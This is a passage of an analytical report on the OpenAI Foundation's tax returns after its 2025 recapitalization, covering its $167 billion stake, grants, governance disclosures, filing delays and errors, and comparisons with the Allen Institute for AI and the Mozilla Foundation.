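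The figure may also overstate how much the foundation could raise by selling. OpenAI Group was a private company at the end of 2025, and few buyers can afford even a small part of a $140.2 billion holding. Appraisers often discount private stock because it is hard to sell. A 20% discount, for instance, would reduce the stake's value by $28 billion. Press accounts of the return do not mention whether the $140.2 billion already includes such a discount.

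The foundation's wealth is also almost entirely in OpenAI. A 10% fall in the company's share price would cost the foundation about $14 billion, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025. Its power to appoint the company's directors comes from the special voting rights, so it could sell stock to reduce this risk without losing that power.

This concentration gives the foundation a financial reason to avoid slowing the company down. OpenAI's position, as summarized by The Chronicle of Philanthropy, is that holding both equity and control lets the foundation's giving grow with the company's success. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a new model, but a delay that lowered the share price would also reduce the money available for grants. The charity had less to lose from a delay under the old structure, because it received nothing from its right to excess profits until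 other holders had reached their caps.

### Grants from 2020 to 2026

The charity's giving has also grown, though on a different scale from its assets. For 2021 and 2022, the table gives total spending, which is an upper limit on grants.

| Year | Grants | Assets at the start of the year | Assets at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About $10.3 million | $31.0 million | $21.4 million |
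| 2021 | At most $1.4 million | $21.4 million | $20.0 million |
| 2022 | At most $1.3 million | $20.0 million | $18.8 million |
| 2023 | $2.6 million | $18.8 million | $22.7 million |
| 2024 | $7.6 million | $22.7 million | $14.7 million |
| 2025 | About $41 million | $14.7 million | About $167 billion |

The charity spent $13.0 million in 2020, including a single $10 million grant to UBI Charitable, the basic income charity linked to Sam Altman. Other grants came to about $0.3 million, the charity's own programs to $0.6 million, and administration to about $2.1 million. The charity's giving fell sharply after 2020.

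The 2024 grants were more varied, and most of the money went to AI safety. OpenAI labeled 14 of them "Superalignment Research Grant", totaling $4,927,000. The two largest of these, $950,000 each, went to Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. Another $1 million went to an AI safety fund and $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Together these safety grants made up 82% of the year's giving.

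The rest went mainly to practical uses of AI. Operation Hope, a financial education charity, received $500,000 for research on AI and economic opportunity. Turnio PBC, the only recipient that was not a charity, also received $500,000, for work with language models in health, education and economics. Khan Academy received $100,000 to bring Khanmigo, its AI tutor, to school districts. Khanmigo runs on OpenAI's models, so this grant also supported an OpenAI customer.

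Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported that the foundation was awarding $40.5 million to 208 organizations, an average of about $195,000 each. Their work included technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy.

The return lists about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organizations. If OpenAI counted all 208 awards in that total, at most about $1 million was left for anything else. Its grants for AI safety research would then have fallen by at least 80% in the year its assets passed $100 billion. The company may have paid for more safety research itself, but that spending would not appear in the charity's grants.

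The $41 million is also almost three times what the charity had at the start of the year. The charity must have received new money, sold or borrowed against something, or recorded grants that it had promised but not yet paid. OpenAI's charity uses accrual accounting, which normally counts an unconditional grant as an expense when the charity promises it. The revenue and liabilities in the full return should show which explanation is right.

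The 2025 grants equaled 0.025% of year-end assets. Private foundations, but not public charities, generally have to distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be roughly $8.4 billion on $167 billion. The comparison is also unfair for 2025 because the foundation had held its stock for only nine weeks by the end of the year and could not have turned much of it into cash quickly.

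The 2026 figures are a better test. When Taylor (2025) announced the recapitalization in *Built to benefit everyone*, he committed the foundation to spend $25 billion but gave no deadline. The money would go initially to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against the risks of AI. In March 2026 the foundation pledged $1 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (2026).

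By early December, the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a spokesperson cited in 东方财富网's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026), a Chinese news report. Those commitments are about 24 times its 2025 grants but only 0.6% of its assets at the end of that year. At $1 billion a year, it would need 25 years to meet the $25 billion commitment.

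### Pay, independence and charity status

Press coverage of the 2025 return focuses on assets and grants and omits the return's answers about pay, independent directors, the mission and public charity status. The recapitalization changed what several of those answers mean, so comparing them directly with earlier years' answers could be misleading.

The most important question about the 2025 return is whether OpenAI Group counts as a related organization. The foundation's 26% stake is less than half the stock by value, so the answer depends on its special voting rights. Those rights let it choose the whole board, so OpenAI Group should qualify. If the foundation treated the company as unrelated, the return could omit the company's payments to Altman and the directors from the pay columns of Part VII, and the company itself from Schedule R.

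The same reasoning could make Schedule R more informative. As managing partner of the old partnerships, the charity did not have to give amounts for most of its dealings with them. A charity that holds a majority of the votes in a corporation does have to give such amounts, so the foundation may have to report them for its larger dealings with OpenAI Group.

Equity could also begin to appear in Part VII. The value of stock that a corporation pays its employees normally counts as wages once they have earned the right to keep it, so it belongs on their W-2s. Profits interests in the old partnerships did not count as wages. However, an executive who received all of their equity before the recapitalization might still show only a modest salary.

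The number of independent directors is harder to interpret than before, because most directors now also sit on the company's board, and a fee for that work fits less easily within the form's exception for reasonable board fees. OpenAI's website lists seven independent directors alongside Altman, but OpenAI does not have to use the form's definition of independence there.

The foundation's public charity status matters most to the structure. If it became a private foundation, it would face the 5% payout rule and a limit on business holdings. That limit generally bars a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20% of a company's voting stock. A foundation that appoints an entire corporate board would far exceed that limit.

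The $167 billion does not itself threaten this status, because Schedule A excludes gains on the sale of investments. The source of the money for grants matters more. Suppose that OpenAI Group donated the whole $41 million for 2025:

- Total support for 2021 to 2025 would be about $47.1 million, including the $6.1 million reported for the first four years.
- Only 2% of the total, about $0.94 million, of the company's gift would count as public support.
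- Adding the $5.03 million from earlier donors would bring public support to $5.97 million, or 12.7%.

That is well below the required third, even if every earlier gift counts in full. The foundation would keep its status for 2025 because of its 2024 percentage, but from 2026 it would have to pass the more flexible 10% test. Selling stock to pay for grants would avoid the problem, since the proceeds would not enter the calculation. The foundation therefore has both a tax and a financial reason to sell some of its shares in the company it controls.

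## Returns of other nonprofit AI organizations

An AI organization's return can reveal much more than OpenAI's recent ones do. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research lab in Seattle, does almost all of its work inside the charity, so its returns show what that work costs and what its senior researchers earn. Like OpenAI, the Mozilla Foundation, which owns the maker of the Firefox browser, runs most of its business through companies, and its return leaves out most of that business. But the foundation also publishes consolidated accounts and its bylaws.

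### The Allen Institute for AI

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, founded the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in 2014. It develops a family of open language models called OLMo and releases their training data and code along with the models.

Ai2's revenue nearly quadrupled from $53.0 million in 2021 to $205.8 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*. Contributions made up 99% of the 2024 total. Ai2 spent $145.4 million that year, just over half of it on pay and benefits.

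The return also shows roughly what Ai2 pays for computing. Siviq, which reproduces the data fields of the 2024 return, lists three cloud computing suppliers among the five highest-paid contractors. Together they received $22.5 million, or 15% of Ai2's spending. OpenAI's nonprofit reported only $51,337 for cloud computing in 2020, after its research had moved to a partnership.

Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, received $2,077,465 in 2024, about 32 times Sam Altman's reported cash pay. Peter Clark, a senior research director, received $1,004,724. Yejin Choi, another senior research director, received $831,597 for working 20 hours a week. In 2022 Ai2's highest-paid person was Oren Etzioni, who received $2,635,099 although he stepped down as chief executive that September.

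The pay that other nonprofit AI organizations report on Form 990 is a better guide to their staff's total pay than the pay OpenAI reports. A charity has no shares to give its staff, so it competes for them mainly with cash, which it reports on the return. The returns could still omit some income, such as gains from a stake in a startup or a second salary from a university.

Ai2 also reported its business investments differently from OpenAI. It listed interests in four companies linked to its startup incubator, with a total market value of $3.8 million. OpenAI's nonprofit entered zero for its investments in the same year.

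An asset's cost can be a misleading measure of its value. For 2024, Ai2 reported selling an interest in AI2 Holdings LLC for $9,551,618. The interest had a cost of $306,468 for tax purposes. If Ai2 had kept it on the balance sheet at that cost, the balance sheet would have shown about 3% of the eventual sale price.

### What readers lost when Ai2 changed forms

Ai2 filed Form 990 for 2021 and 2022, then Form 990-PF, the return for private foundations, for 2023 and 2024. The change implies that it no longer qualified as a public charity. Ai2 reported that it was an operating foundation, a private foundation that mainly runs its own programs instead of making grants.

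The two forms differ in what they reveal about governance:

| Subject | Form 990 | Form 990-PF |
|---|---|---|
| Large donors | Names withheld from the public | Names public |
| Independent directors and governance policies | Part VI | No equivalent |
| Pay from related organizations | Separate column in Part VII | No such column |
| Highest-paid other employees | Top five above $100,000 | Top five above $50,000 |
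| Subsidiaries | Schedule R | A short statement on controlled entities |
| Deals with insiders | Schedule L, above certain thresholds | Questions about self-dealing, which tax law mostly forbids |

Ai2's returns since 2022 do not give the number of independent directors or show whether it has a whistleblower or conflict-of-interest policy. The 2024 return lists seven unpaid directors who each worked one hour a week. One is Jody Allen, the founder's sister. It lists Farhadi only as an officer, whereas Altman sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

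ProPublica marks Ai2's 2022 return as reporting conflict-of-interest transactions. That was the last year Ai2 had to describe such transactions on Schedule L.

In exchange, the public gained the right to see who funds the lab without having to trace gifts through donors' own records, as TechCrunch had done. Those records are still useful as a check, and they also reveal smaller supporters. For example, Gates Foundation's *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records a commitment of $750,952 to improve public understanding of AI, which is less than 0.4% of the contributions Ai2 received in 2024.

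The same trade-off would apply to the OpenAI Foundation if it lost its public charity status. Its return could also list Altman with no pay, since his salary comes from a related organization.

Subsidiaries could conceal little of Ai2's activity. Ai2 reports only one controlled entity, a company in Israel. In 2024 it gave that company $2,726,433 for research and access to cloud computing, less than 2% of Ai2's total spending. Because the company was not a charity, Ai2 had to report how it supervised the grant, and it stated that the company had spent the full amount and diverted none of it.

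### The Mozilla Foundation

Mozilla's structure is closer to OpenAI's. The Mozilla Foundation is a charity that owns several taxable companies. The largest is Mozilla Corporation, which develops Firefox, and the newest include Mozilla.ai, an AI company launched in 2023. According to Mozilla, revenue from search engines and other sources funds the companies, which pay royalties to the foundation.

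The Mozilla Foundation's own return covers only a small part of the Mozilla group's finances. ProPublica's *Mozilla Foundation* lists revenue of $37.2 million and assets of $123.3 million for 2024. Mozilla (2025) reports $658.5 million of Firefox-related income for that year and about $1.4 billion in reserves across the whole group.

The Mozilla Foundation keeps its own work separate from its companies' work in its return. *Form 990 (2021)* (2022) describes a privacy guide for shoppers, a study of YouTube's recommendations and a public collection of voice recordings. It puts the cost of the foundation's programs at $17.1 million and repeats the amount for each program in the text. OpenAI's returns, in contrast, describe products that its companies paid for.

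#### Executive pay from the companies

Mitchell Baker, the Mozilla Foundation's chair, received $6,098,858 in 2024, ten times as much as its president, Mark Surman. Baker was also chief executive of Mozilla Corporation until February of that year. The foundation marks her as "Paid Only By A Related For Profit" in its list of directors and staff. OpenAI discloses less about the source of its directors' fees.

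Baker's pay rose from $1.1 million in 2016 to a peak of $6.9 million in 2022. The charity's public returns show this increase, even though a company paid all of it. These figures also leave out less equity than OpenAI's. The foundation reported that it owned 100% of Mozilla Corporation in 2017, which left no ordinary shares for executives to hold.

However, the return's information about the companies depends on who sits on the charity's board. From 2014 to 2017 the foundation listed three people each year with pay from a related organization. Since 2018 it has listed only Baker. The 2024 list does not include Laura Chambers, who succeeded her at Mozilla Corporation, or anyone identified as an executive of Mozilla.ai. If a future chair takes no salary from the companies, the column for related-organization pay will be empty even if the companies' executives earn as much as before.

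The foundation pays its other directors itself, so unlike OpenAI's directors, they do not take fees from the companies they supervise. Eight of them received $409,997 in total for 2024, less than half of what OpenAI's eight outside directors received.

#### A completed Schedule R

Mozilla Foundation's *Schedule R (Form 990)* (2018), which covers 2017, shows what the schedule looks like with the figures filled in. The foundation reported these amounts for Mozilla Corporation:

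- **Income:** $540,076,115
- **Assets at year-end:** $569,032,234
- **Ownership:** 100%
- **Trademark license fee paid to the foundation:** $10,073,509
- **Dividends paid to the foundation:** $91,198
- **Payments from the foundation for services and shared facilities:** $540,426

The license fee was 49% of the foundation's revenue, so the foundation depended heavily on a company it was supposed to supervise. The same fee was less than 2% of the company's income, so very little of the money Firefox earned reached the foundation that year.

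At the end of 2017 the Mozilla Foundation reported total assets of $33.4 million, although its wholly owned company had assets 17 times as large. OpenAI is therefore not the only nonprofit to report a low value for a subsidiary. However, Mozilla's return gave the company's size a few pages later, while OpenAI left the matching columns blank for 2024.

Legal rules explain part of the contrast. The Mozilla Foundation wholly owns Mozilla Corporation, so it had to report amounts for its larger transactions with the corporation, whereas OpenAI could omit most such amounts. This does not explain why OpenAI's returns lack ownership percentages.

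#### Accounts and governing documents

Mozilla publishes its 2024 return alongside audited financial statements that consolidate the foundation and its companies. Mozilla Foundation's *Annual Reports and Financials* has the same two documents for 2021 through 2023, along with the foundation's articles of incorporation, bylaws and letters confirming its tax exemption. One version of the page also lists its conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI stopped offering these kinds of documents to the public.

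State law may account for some of this openness. California requires nonprofits to publish audited accounts once their revenue reaches $2 million. The Mozilla Foundation's royalties alone put it far above that threshold, which OpenAI's nonprofit has not always reached because it received no comparable income from its companies. But Mozilla also posts its bylaws, which federal rules do not require, and it puts everything online so that readers don't have to ask.

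Mozilla Corporation has a single owner, while OpenAI's business has outside investors and competitors who would study its costs closely. OpenAI therefore has reason to be cautious about disclosing detailed contracts or research budgets, but less reason to withhold consolidated totals, since companies with outside investors routinely prepare consolidated accounts and OpenAI had audited ones for 2020.

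Even consolidated accounts need not show what Mozilla.ai spent or whether it made a loss, because they combine the results of many companies. They also do not list what each executive earned.

### The three organizations side by side

The table uses 2024 returns except where it gives another year.

| | OpenAI's nonprofit | Mozilla Foundation | Allen Institute for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form filed | Form 990 | Form 990 | Form 990-PF |
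| Activity inside the filing organization | Mainly grants; the companies do the research | Grants, research and campaigns; the companies run Firefox and Mozilla.ai | Almost all |
| Filing organization's spending | $7.8 million | $41.2 million | $145.4 million |
| Pay visible | Small salaries, directors' fees and three unnamed holders of equity | The foundation's own leaders, plus Baker's pay from a company | Officers and the five highest-paid other employees, including researchers |
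| Figures for related organizations | Mostly blank | Income, assets, ownership and payments complete for 2017 | No Schedule R; grant to the Israeli company reported |
| Audited accounts | "No" to both separate and consolidated accounts | Consolidated accounts published beside the return | The form does not ask |
| Governing documents | None available except as the law requires | Articles and bylaws online | The form does not ask |

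An organization's structure seems to matter most to how informative its returns are. When OpenAI did its research inside the charity, from 2016 to 2018, its returns reported large payrolls and named researchers, much as Ai2's do now. OpenAI's returns became far less informative after 2019, although the same organization was filing the same form. Comparing its earlier and later returns avoids the objection that the three organizations differ in size and purpose.

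A charity can make up for much of what its structure conceals. Mozilla also works mainly through companies, and its return alone gives a poor idea of the group's finances, but it fills that gap by choosing to publish additional documents in one place.

Three organizations are too few to show how common either approach is. They also do not show that disclosure leads to better decisions. A reader knows far more about Baker's pay than about Greg Brockman's equity, but Mozilla's board may not have set her pay more carefully.

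### EleutherAI and Anthropic

EleutherAI, a research group known for releasing open language models and training data, is a much smaller nonprofit. Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*, a profile in a commercial database, lists $2.8 million in revenue and $845,000 in assets. It classifies the institute as a public charity, tax-exempt since November 2023, and has no data on officers' pay.

At that size the institute must file the full Form 990, including Part VI and the list of directors. The blank in the profile is weak evidence about pay, because the database may be incomplete. If EleutherAI does its research inside the charity, its full return should describe the lab about as well as Ai2's early returns did.

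No Form 990 describes the governance of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose members of its board. It has never been a charity, so it does not have to answer the form's questions about independent directors, conflicts of interest or executive pay. The prospectus for its 2026 stock market listing discloses some of the same information under securities law.

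Because Anthropic files no Form 990, outsiders have to rely on other documents to assess its governance. The lack of a return does not indicate that Anthropic is governed worse than OpenAI. It does limit what the public can learn about pay. Form 990 shows what Dario Amodei earned at OpenAI's nonprofit in 2018, but not what he has earned since co-founding Anthropic.

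## Delay, errors and weak checking

OpenAI tends to file its nonprofit's return about ten and a half months after the year ends, close to the latest date the rules allow. By then, most of the decisions the return could have informed have been made. The 2024 return also contains mistakes that a careful reading would have caught, although its arithmetic is sound. The public learned more important information about OpenAI from state officials, a lawsuit and a leak than from the returns, and often sooner.

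### How late the returns are

OpenAI filed its 2018 return on November 15, 2019, the last day of its extension, according to Civic Intelligence. Sam Altman signed the 2023 return two days before the extended deadline and the 2024 return on the last day. When a return is filed on the last day of the extension, an event on January 1 takes 22.5 months to appear in it, and an event on December 31 takes 10.5 months. The average delay is 16.5 months, compared with 10.5 months without the extension.

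| Event | Return that covers it | When the return was ready | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces its capped-profit partnership, March 11, 2019 | 2019 | November 16, 2020, at the extended deadline | Up to 20 months |
| The board dismisses Altman, November 17, 2023 | 2023 | Signed November 13, 2024 | 12 months |
| All outside directors begin to receive fees, during 2024 | 2024 | Signed November 17, 2025 | 10.5 to 22.5 months |
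| OpenAI completes its recapitalization, October 28, 2025 | 2025 | Press report on December 1, 2026 | 13 months |

By November 2020, everything important about OpenAI's 2019 restructuring had been settled. OpenAI had moved most of its staff and taken $1 billion from Microsoft. The 2018 return came out eight months after the restructuring was announced. Its only hint of the change was OpenAI's "Yes" to the question of whether the charity wholly owned a disregarded entity, the kind of company OpenAI used as the partnership's general partner.

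The 2023 return came too late for the board crisis, since OpenAI had rebuilt its board and closed its investigation by March 2024. It was in time for the next dispute, over a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI was considering that plan when Altman signed the return, and dropped it in May 2025. The return's answers about independent directors and executives' equity were relevant to the plan, even though they described the previous year.

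The delay mattered most for directors' pay. The nonprofit's directors approved the recapitalization in October 2025. Altman did not sign the return disclosing the fees each outside director had received from a related organization until 20 days after the deal closed. If OpenAI had filed by the ordinary deadline of May 15, 2025, critics would have had those figures more than five months before closing. The attorneys general could have asked for them at any time, so the delay probably affected the public debate more than the official review.

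The 2024 return mentioned the recapitalization only as a change of name, so its financial results did not appear until the 2025 return. By then OpenAI had long since announced the main terms. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) also quotes a New York Times report that the foundation's stake had almost certainly gained value since the end of 2025. However, the return's figures on grants are still directly relevant to the open question of how the foundation should spend its money.

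### Mistakes in the 2024 return

OpenAI described the charity as "the governing body for all of OpenAI" in its 2023 return and as "the governing body for all of OpenAI Foundation" in its 2024 return. The OpenAI Foundation is the charity itself, so the new description means that the charity governs only itself. Someone apparently replaced the old name with the new one without rereading the result. The same edit changed OpenAI Scholars, an education program that began in 2018, to "OpenAI Foundation Scholars".

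The slip is unlikely to mislead anyone, because OpenAI refers to the charity's control of the for-profit entities two sentences later and lists them on Schedule R, but it occurs in the return's plainest statement of who governs OpenAI.

Schedule R has a more practical error, which could lead readers to look for companies' founding documents in the wrong state. OpenAI listed California as the legal domicile of all seven US companies related to the charity. A company's legal domicile is the state under whose law it exists, which may not be the state where it has its offices. OpenAI had earlier given Delaware for one of the seven, OpenAI LLC. The other six entries may be wrong in the same way, since all seven companies share the charity's San Francisco address and the preparer may have copied the state from it. Readers can settle each case by searching Delaware's public register of companies.

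The list of grants has smaller mistakes:

- The ZIP code for the University of Virginia is 54600, which is the first five digits of the university's tax number.
- The city for Washington University in St. Louis is "Missouri".
- The total of 21 charities counts the University of Michigan twice.

OpenAI also contradicted itself on Schedule O about who pays the charity's officers. It wrote in one entry that a related organization pays the officers other than Altman, but in another that the charity itself paid a "modest portion" of the treasurer's compensation. Similarly, OpenAI answered "Yes" to having a written joint-venture policy but explained that it had none for its subsidiaries.

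The numbers are much more consistent. The 22 grants add up to $7,610,333, the total on the first page. The pay of the 12 people in Part VII matches the totals below it, and the fall in net assets equals the year's deficit. The 2023 grants, which OpenAI spread over two schedules, also match their total to the dollar.

Readers can trust the totals on Form 990 more than the ticked boxes and descriptions, because tax software can check a sum but not whether a sentence makes sense or a "Yes" is true. However, most of the form's governance information is in the boxes and descriptions.

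Several people had a chance to catch these errors. An outside accounting firm, Fontanello Duffield & Otake, prepared the return, as it had for 2018 and 2023. OpenAI reported that an audit committee made up only of independent directors then reviewed and approved it, and that every director received a copy before filing. The errors show that a committee's approval does not guarantee a close reading, but they are weak evidence about how the board handles larger matters.

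### Accounts without an audit

For 2024, OpenAI reported that an independent accountant had compiled or reviewed the charity's financial statements. In a compilation, the accountant arranges management's figures into statements without testing them. In a review, the accountant also questions management and looks for figures that seem unusual. Only an audit tests the figures against evidence such as contracts and confirmations from banks. The form uses one question for both compilations and reviews, so readers cannot tell which the charity had.

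OpenAI's 2024 answer indicated weaker checking than in 2023, when it reported that consolidated, audited statements had included the charity. OpenAI gave no reason for the change. The group's audit may have begun to cover only companies below the charity, or the 2024 answer may be another mistake.

On the 2018 return, OpenAI made a large adjustment to the charity's net assets that outsiders cannot check. The charity began that year with net assets of $7,129,835 and ran a deficit of $1,580,378, which should have left $5,549,457. It reported $2,172,385, which is 61% less. OpenAI entered the difference of $3,377,072 as "Net Audited Financial Statement Adj Not Reflected On Return". That label does not explain what the adjustment was for, and OpenAI answered "No" when asked on the same return whether the charity had audited statements.

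The IRS examines well under 1% of exempt organizations' returns each year, so most errors of this kind never meet an official reader.

Charity raters do not make up for this weak checking either. Charity Navigator, which rates US charities for donors, tells them to "Proceed with Caution" about OpenAI. It bases the warning on news stories about the restructuring and the attorneys general, and cites nothing from the returns. The notice also misprints "Long Beach Post" as "Lthatg Beach Post", apparently because someone trying to change "reported on" to "reported that" replaced the "on" in "Long" instead.

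### What state officials obtained

The attorneys general of California and Delaware released their terms for the recapitalization in October 2025, about 13 months before the return for that year became known. The terms cover matters that are not on Form 990, such as the safety committee's power to stop a release. A state can also enforce them, whereas a return only describes a year that has ended.

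In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of the company's unusual governance structure. This is direct evidence of financial pressure on the nonprofit's control, which no line of Form 990 would have revealed. But the letter was advocacy, and OpenAI had reason to stress how much the old structure cost it. The letter was also no more carefully checked than the return, since the lawyers misspelled the names of two of the nonprofit's directors.

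### What *Musk v. OpenAI* revealed and left undecided

Elon Musk first sued OpenAI in March 2024 and refiled the case in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). At the trial in April and May 2026, OpenAI's founders testified under oath and disclosed information that its Form 990s had left out for years, above all the value of the executives' equity.

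On May 18, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They had deliberated for about two hours, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, and said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

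The outcome of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI depended on when he learned the facts. OpenAI argued that he had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years to sue over unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal (2026). The jury found that he knew of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

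The jurors' verdict form covered only the time limits for suing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), so they did not decide whether OpenAI had misused a charity. OpenAI's victory is not evidence that it treated the charity fairly, and Musk's accusation that executives stole it remains unproven. He announced the next day that he would appeal.

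Late returns could matter in a dispute like this. Suppose a donor first learns of a January transaction from a return published 22.5 months later. If the time limit for suing runs from the transaction, the donor has 13.5 months left under a three-year limit and about six weeks under a two-year limit. If it runs from when the donor should have known of the transaction, it may start when the return is published. Neither argument would have helped Musk much, because OpenAI had announced its partnership publicly in 2019.

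The returns can also correct accounts of the trial. They fit OPB's description, that Musk gave his $38 million over OpenAI's first years, but not SiliconANGLE's, that he donated it at the time of the launch in 2015. All donors together gave $13.8 million in 2016, and the charity's net assets at the end of that year exactly equaled the year's surplus, so it had carried over nothing from 2015.

Testimony is also an imperfect source on governance, because lawyers choose questions to win a case and witnesses may remember selectively. But an opposing lawyer can challenge an evasive answer on the spot, as happened when Musk had to put a figure on his donations. Nobody questions a charity this way when it leaves a column of Schedule R blank.

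### The leaked accounts

In June 2026 the journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited financial statements for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. The Deep Dive's *Leaked* (2026) reports revenue of $13.07 billion, up from $3.7 billion in 2024, total costs of $34 billion, and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. It also reports a $17 billion bill from Microsoft.

The charity's own revenue for 2024 was $691,271, or about 0.02% of what the business took in that year. Someone reading only the return could not have known whether the charity controlled a profitable company or one that spent far more than it earned. The difference matters for governance because a company that constantly needs new money gives its investors more influence over the board.

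Even audited figures can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's net loss was $38.5 billion, according to Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*. Particle.news' *Leaked Audited OpenAI 2025 Financials Show $13.07B Revenue and $38.5B Loss* attributes most of it to a non-cash charge of $41.55 billion related to the recapitalization. But that charge and the operating loss of about $21 billion total $62.5 billion, so gains or other credits of about $24 billion must have offset part of them. Some analysts put the underlying loss at only about $8 billion. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, wrote of the leak that "it's hard to know what to think".

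The leaked accounts appeared more than five months before the press reported on the 2025 return, and they covered far more money. But readers cannot count on another leak, and most know these accounts only through summaries. Company accounts also do not normally list each director's earnings or give the number of independent members on a charity's board.

OpenAI's Irish subsidiary routinely publishes audited accounts. Deloitte's Irish firm signed its audit of the 2024 accounts in OpenAI Ireland (2025) on July 15, 2025, four months before Altman signed the charity's 2024 return. The auditors' opinion refers to a profit for 2024. OpenAI left this subsidiary's income and assets blank on Schedule R. The public therefore got better-checked information about one subsidiary under Irish company law than about the charity at the top of the group under US tax law.

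### What a listed company must disclose

Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its share prospectus on June 1, 2026, according to PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026). US securities regulators review such a draft in private, but the company must publish the document before it markets its shares to investors. Several of the rules for listed companies address the same subjects as Form 990 and demand more:

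| Subject | Form 990 | Securities rules |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | The filing organization's own, with no audit required | Consolidated and audited |
| Executives' equity | Names and amounts on Schedule J, with no set method of valuation | Estimated fair value when granted, for each top executive |
| Deals with insiders | The charity's own deals; companies count if insiders hold more than 35% | Deals above $120,000 that involve the company or its subsidiaries, if an insider has a material interest |
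| Departure of a chief executive | In the next annual return | Within four business days |

Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to report more about its executives' profits interests than their liquidation value of zero. It would also have had to report Altman's November 2023 dismissal within days. The rule on insiders might still not have covered OpenAI's deal with Reddit, because it generally exempts an interest that comes only from owning less than 10% of the other company.

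Companies also have stronger reasons to get a prospectus right. Investors who lose money because of a material misstatement can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares. The maximum penalty for an incorrect Form 990 is $13,000 for a charity as small on paper as OpenAI's nonprofit was in 2024.

Securities disclosure exists to protect investors, so it covers some questions of public concern less fully. It does not require a company to show that it served a mission, and a decision that harms the public may be immaterial to the share price. If OpenAI lists its shares, its securities filings would complement Form 990 by adding the company's audited accounts and executive pay, while the foundation would still report its own grants, policies and board on Form 990.

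### Proposals for better disclosure

#### Consolidated accounts

The most direct remedy for OpenAI's case would be to require consolidated, audited accounts from any charity that controls a much larger business. OpenAI could follow the Mozilla Foundation's example at little extra cost, because its business already has audited accounts.

One objection is that competitors could study the figures. Others are that totals hide the results of single companies and that donors might think a charity can spend money that belongs to its subsidiary. For a small charity with a modest trading company, an audit could also cost more than it is worth to readers. A size threshold would answer that last objection if it included the revenue of controlled companies. California's audit rule counts only the charity's own revenue, so OpenAI's nonprofit fell below the threshold in 2024 while it controlled a business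 with $3.7 billion in sales.

#### Earlier deadlines

Congress could shorten the six-month filing extension for charities that are large or control large businesses. A shorter extension would have put the fees of OpenAI's directors on record before the recapitalization.

Charities that invest in partnerships often need tax forms from them before filing, and a partnership with its own extension may not send those until September. This was a weak excuse for OpenAI, which controlled its partnerships and reported no income from them for 2024. The risk of mistakes is a better objection to filing sooner, but OpenAI made many even with the full extension, and a second reading would have caught most of them.

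#### Prompt notice of major events

The law could also require a charity to give public notice within days of replacing its chief executive, changing most of its board or transferring a large part of its assets. Listed companies already do something similar.

Such notices could easily contain little information. OpenAI's board announced Altman's dismissal on the day it happened, but its statement that he had not been consistently candid left almost everything unexplained. A notice issued after a transfer of assets also comes too late to change the terms. OpenAI has promised Delaware's attorney general advance notice of major changes in governance. This gives an official with legal power time to object, but the notice need not be made public.

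#### Enforcement of the existing form

The cheapest option is to make charities answer questions the IRS already asks. On Schedule J, charities must name the people who received equity, but OpenAI did not. Software could reject a return that omits those names or lists a partnership without an ownership percentage.

Automatic checks would also cause problems. A preparer who does not know an amount might enter zero to get past the software, which would replace a blank with a false figure. Requiring dollar values for private equity could also produce numbers with little meaning, a problem that requiring only names would avoid.
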